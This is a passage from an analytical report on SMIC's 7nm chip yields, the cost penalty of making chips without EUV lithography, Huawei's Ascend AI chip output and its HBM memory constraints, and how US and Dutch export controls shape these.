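What counts as a good yield also depends on die size. Reuters put the threshold for commercial viability at over 70%, but at a defect density of 0.07, even TSMC would get only 63% on a 665 mm² die. The Financial Times reported a more plausible target for chips of this size. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), which cites that report, Huawei was aiming for 60%, in line with the industry standard for similar chips. Tsai and Li write in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the Ascend line had already become profitable at close to 40%. Morgan Stanley's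 figure of 70% by 2027 looks ambitious, because it would require a defect density of about 0.05, lower than the 0.07 used here for TSMC.

The formula underestimates the yield of large dies when defects cluster, because ten defects on the same die ruin only one die, while ten spread across the wafer can ruin up to ten. A common correction adds a clustering parameter, α, giving Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α). With α set to 2 and the phone chip's yield still at 70%, the yield rises from 35% to 41% at 400 mm² and from 18% to 26% at 665 mm², which narrows the advantage of smaller dies but doesn't eliminate it.

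Some faulty dies can still be sold. AI chips contain many identical computing units, so a designer can switch off a broken one and sell the die as a slower product. Tom's Hardware suggests that Cambricon may do this, and its 20% yield may include only dies that meet the full specification.

A die without defects can still fail because it runs too slowly or uses too much power. Patel and colleagues considered parametric yield, the share of dies that pass speed and power tests, more important than defect density, but said SMIC's was unknown. A company can raise this yield by relaxing the tests, but its chips will then be less consistent. They took the small differences reported between Huawei phones as a sign that SMIC hadn't needed to relax its tests.

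### The cost of a working chip

The cost of a working die combines wafer cost and yield:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

If a SMIC wafer costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as TSMC's and a third as many dies work, each working die costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. SMIC's N+3 is also about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, so the same design needs a die about 22% larger. That raises the cost of a working die to between 5.1 and 5.5 times TSMC's, before counting the lower yield of the larger die.

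This calculation assumes the Financial Times' price premium applies to wafers, but the newspaper wrote about "products". Contract chipmakers usually sell whole wafers, and the customer bears the loss from faulty dies. If SMIC charges for working chips, its price already includes the cost of faulty ones, and Huawei pays only 1.4 to 1.5 times as much per chip. Kiwoom's analyst, Park Yoo-ak, attributed the 50% premium to low yield. If he is right, multiplying the two figures counts the same loss twice.

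A chip's price can also be far from its production cost. German broadcaster DW reports that Beijing has supported its chip industry with huge subsidies and tax breaks, which could let SMIC sell below cost. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage that should allow SMIC to charge more. In the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*, a procurement executive says almost every Chinese AI chipmaker has sold out.

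SMIC's net profit rose 123.4% in the third quarter of 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* for China's state-run Global Times. That figure covers the whole company, including its many older processes, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Estimated cost increases are generally smaller than the price premium. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Since lithography was about 30% of the process cost, they estimated a total increase of around 20%, not counting yield loss. The true increase is larger if their lithography share excludes the extra etching and deposition, and the rough mask-count estimate above was about 50%. TSMC's N7 was also made without EUV, so the lack of EUV explains little of the premium at 7nm.

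The yield ratio is just as uncertain, because it changes with chip size. The next table keeps the 40 to 50% wafer premium but replaces the fixed one-third with yields from the formula. It shows the cost of a working SMIC die as a multiple of the cost of a working TSMC die, assuming TSMC has 0.07 defects per square centimetre.

| Die area | SMIC at D = 0.14 | SMIC at D = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 1.5–1.7 | 1.8–1.9 |
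| 400 mm² | 1.9–2.0 | 3.0–3.2 |
| 665 mm² | 2.2–2.4 | 5.0–5.3 |

Only the 665 mm² die at the higher defect density fits the Financial Times' ratio, with SMIC's yield at 28% of TSMC's. A phone chip would fit only if SMIC had about 0.87 defects per square centimetre, 12 times TSMC's level. SMIC's phone chip would then yield only 30%, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei selling the processor in large numbers. If the ratio was accurate, the newspaper's sources were probably referring to large AI dies, and the fourfold penalty shouldn't be applied to phone chips.

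If SMIC's wafers cost the same as TSMC's, the difference in yield alone would make SMIC's dies 1.1 to 3.5 times as expensive across the same table.

The penalty on a finished AI chip is smaller still, because the logic die is only part of its cost. Zafar reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that a 910B would cost Huawei RMB 50,000 in 2025, or about $7,000. The bank assumed 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, or about 23 working dies. Even if a wafer cost $25,000, each working die would account for only about $1,100 of the $7,000. The rest would have to cover memory, packaging, testing and profit.

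## What the penalty says about export controls

### The rules in late 2026

SMIC patterns its layers repeatedly because the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Also in 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology, according to Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (2026). SMIC joined the list in December 2020. The listings, and later rules built on them, cut Huawei off from TSMC and made it harder for SMIC to buy other equipment, parts and software.

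DUV immersion machines are easier to get than EUV machines. The Dutch have required export licences for some of ASML's advanced models since September 2023 and for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). Sales are still possible with a licence. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified to Congress that certain Chinese firms could still buy the NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chip, although it can also print 7nm ones. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that even some SMIC factories could buy it. ASML is also allowed to maintain the machines it has already sold in China, though Tom's Hardware reports that it is not allowed to upgrade them in ways that greatly improve their performance.

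The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would close most of these gaps. It would ban both the sale of immersion machines to all of China and their servicing, including repairs, calibration, software updates and technical advice. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington could impose its own on their exports.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, since Congress had been considering it for the same package. None of them had become law by 5 December.

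### Less computing power, from fewer and weaker chips

Epoch AI argues that the controls work, citing how little computing power Huawei can produce. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same peak speed. It estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and concludes that export controls have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

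Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and each has on average about 15% of the computing power. Huawei's total is therefore about 4% of Nvidia's. N+3 has half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, which explains a factor of about two in the difference per chip. Nvidia's larger dies, better designs and higher power budgets explain the rest. Huawei makes fewer chips mainly because it lacks memory. The overall gap therefore reflects all the export controls together, plus Nvidia's lead in design, and the lack of EUV machines accounts for only part of it.

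The effect of the controls is clearer in the manufacturing processes Huawei can no longer use than in the cost of SMIC's 7nm wafers. Ahmad and Wagner recount that Huawei was once the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first on N5. Huawei's Kirin 9000 phone chip used N5 in 2020, but the Kirin 9030, which went on sale five years later, uses a less dense process than N5.

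The chip also needs far more power than its rivals. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs. Still, wafer prices don't include this part of the penalty, which leaves customers with higher electricity bills and shorter battery life.

### A premium that Beijing can afford

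The money is less of an obstacle. If a working Ascend die costs roughly $1,100, as estimated earlier, and TSMC could make the same die for a fifth of that, the penalty would be $880 a die. With two logic dies in each chip and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends, the total would be about $2.6 billion a year, and less with the smaller dies of the Ascend 950.

By comparison, SMIC and other Chinese firms spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five leading American and allied suppliers, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A government that wants its own chip industry for strategic reasons can cover a few billion dollars more. CNAS adds that weaker chips' high power consumption matters less in a country that is building new energy sources ten times faster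 than the United States.

Huawei's customers may not notice much of the premium either. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the memory-rich version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters more for some tasks in running AI models. In practice, Nvidia's better software would increase its advantage in computing and give it one in memory bandwidth.

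The penalty can also shrink, since yields tend to rise as engineers learn a process, and the reported yield of the Ascend 910C has already doubled. Chinese chipmakers have plenty of machines to practise on. About 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 went to China, which the American Enterprise Institute estimates at about 90 machines. The institute expects China to make millions of high-end logic dies in 2026 "even assuming terrible yield rates". It quotes a yield as low as 20% for SMIC's 5nm process, but Reuters' source gave the same figure for the 910C on N+2, so the institute's figure may actually be for N+2.

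### How yield limits the number of chips

A subsidy can cover the cost of a ruined wafer, but it can't give back the machine time. This connects the cost penalty to the purpose of the controls, which is to limit how much computing power China has:

working dies per year = (exposures per year / exposures per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

Repeated patterning requires more exposures per wafer, and defects reduce the share of chips that work, so the two losses multiply. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

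Its figures also give an estimate of one machine's output. At 275 wafers an hour, an immersion machine that never stopped would make 2.4 million exposures a year. If it makes half that many, and all 83 masks in Jones's model of a 7nm process without EUV need an immersion exposure, it can process about 14,000 wafers a year. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, each wafer yields 14 working dies of 665 mm², for a total of about 200,000 dies a year. At 0.07, the density assumed for TSMC, the total would be about 720,000.

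The count is pessimistic because factories print the coarser layers on simpler machines. Even so, the 90 machines China bought in 2024 could support about 1.3 million wafers a year, more than twice Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Lithography machines are scarce for SMIC only because Chinese factories also need them for memory and older chips, and because a production line needs many other tools. If Beijing gave advanced logic priority, SMIC could make up for a poor yield by running more wafers, as long as it had enough of the other tools.

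### Memory runs out before wafers do

Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. They thought Ascend would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. They wrote that this would produce millions of dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones. Millions a year is realistic, since 14 working dies per wafer would give about 3.4 million a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs.

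Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low, without giving its source. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Excluding the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC would not reconcile the two estimates, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

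Most of those dies would have had no memory to pair with. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and China's stockpile reached 13 million. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would add only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had unlimited HBM.

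Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is higher, at 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds, because Huawei found ways around the shortage. Half of them are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled and smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use HBM made in China, close to the earlier forecast.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's model takes its figures for HBM wafer capacity from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. SemiAnalysis also argues for stricter controls and sells industry research, including paid teardowns that its N+3 article advertises several times. Beijing's priorities support the same conclusion, though. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

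The yield formula gives another check on whether wafers are the limit. The next table shows how many wafers a month Huawei would need for its AI chips at the three defect densities used earlier. The second row uses Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. It assumes chips like the Ascend 950, each worth about half an H100. Neither row accounts for chips lost in packaging.

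| Ascend output | D = 0.07 | D = 0.14 | D = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips in 2026 | 3,100 | 4,500 | 8,700 |
| 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 | 37,000–56,000 | 49,000–73,000 | 80,000–120,000 |

Even at the worst of these yields, Ascend chips would use about 15% of SMIC's estimated capacity in 2026. Doubling the yield would save money and free wafers for other customers, but it would not increase Ascend output without more memory.

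By 2030, yield could determine whether there is enough capacity to make Huawei's AI chips. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, these chips alone would need at least all of the capacity forecast for 2027, while at 0.07 they would need about half to two-thirds of it. SMIC will probably have expanded by 2030, and better designs should get more computing from each die, so the share of capacity needed may be lower.

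Epoch AI expects the change to begin around 2028. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. Huawei could respond by using more logic per gigabyte of memory, which Epoch AI notes could make SMIC's wafers the bottleneck.

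Wafer supply may already be the main constraint for other Chinese chip designers. Liang and Li wrote in July 2026 that SMIC's limited 7nm capacity, which some 15 companies were competing for, was a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. They did not compare wafer supply with memory supply, and a company without Huawei's standing could be short of wafers while Huawei is short of HBM.

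The shortage is still hard to reconcile with the capacity estimates. At the 70% yield Epoch AI assumes, making 40 million phone chips a year would take about 10,000 wafers a month. Phone and Ascend chips together would leave about 40,000 of SMIC's 60,000 monthly wafers for everyone else. If 15 companies can't get enough, SMIC's usable capacity is probably smaller than Patel and colleagues thought, or its yields are worse than those in the table.

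### What could change the penalty

A ban on servicing ASML's immersion machines in China could reduce chip output sooner than a ban on new sales. China already has about 343 of the machines, according to Huxiu, so a sales ban would take years to have much effect. Without servicing, machines could drift out of alignment and ruin more dies, or stop working altogether. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML has to maintain the machines about every six months, and it predicts that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without that maintenance. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says other technicians could take over the work and that China would then build a service industry beyond Western influence. Neither CNAS nor Fouquet gives data on how quickly an unserviced machine gets worse.

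The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise". If the bill passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026).

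ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up Chinese competitors (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in the outcome, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. CNAS answers that Beijing wanted its own machines long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets from the Made in China 2025 plan for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. These targets support CNAS's point, but they don't settle whether Chinese chipmakers would have bought unproven domestic machines while ASML's were freely available.

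China's domestic DUV lithography machines have now reached early production. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* gives a planned output of about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025. The Chinese machines depend on foreign parts, mostly Japanese, and factories take longer to trust them because they are less reliable than ASML's. Tom's Hardware reports that they print 28nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7nm with multi-patterning, but their makers have not disclosed their speed or overlay.

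Poor overlay would lower yields most on layers that need several aligned exposures. SMIC could avoid much of that loss by using Chinese machines for coarser layers and keeping its ASML machines for the critical ones. Twenty-five machines would equal only about 7% of China's ASML fleet, so for now they matter more as insurance against a sales ban than as extra capacity. A Chinese EUV machine would make much of the repeated patterning unnecessary, but CNAS expects the reported prototype to reach commercial use in 2030 at the earliest.

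Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, a competitor in the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction. Huawei is also building its own factories. A new factory usually starts with poor yields, so the average penalty might rise at first even as the number of working chips grows. Spreading the process also weakens rules that name particular companies, because officials have to find and list each new factory.

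Huawei's LogicFolding splits a circuit between two or more dies and bonds them face to face. This fits more transistors in each square millimetre of the package without finer patterning, and it shortens some of the wires. For its first phone chip built this way, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area and 41% lower power. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most of the bonding and polishing tools. Besi, a Dutch maker of these bonding tools, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

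The density figures for Huawei are inflated because they count the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a stacked AMD chip from 2026 would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre by the same method, compared with the 295 million implied by Huawei's plans for 2031.

Stacking also makes yield more important. In Epoch AI's example, if Huawei bonded untested dies, about half of the stacks would work for a phone chip, but only about 1% would work for dies of 800 mm². Testing the dies first would avoid most of that loss, but each chip would still need at least two good dies, and bonding would ruin some of them. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, when its memory supply may have grown enough that SMIC's wafer supply limits how many chips it can make.
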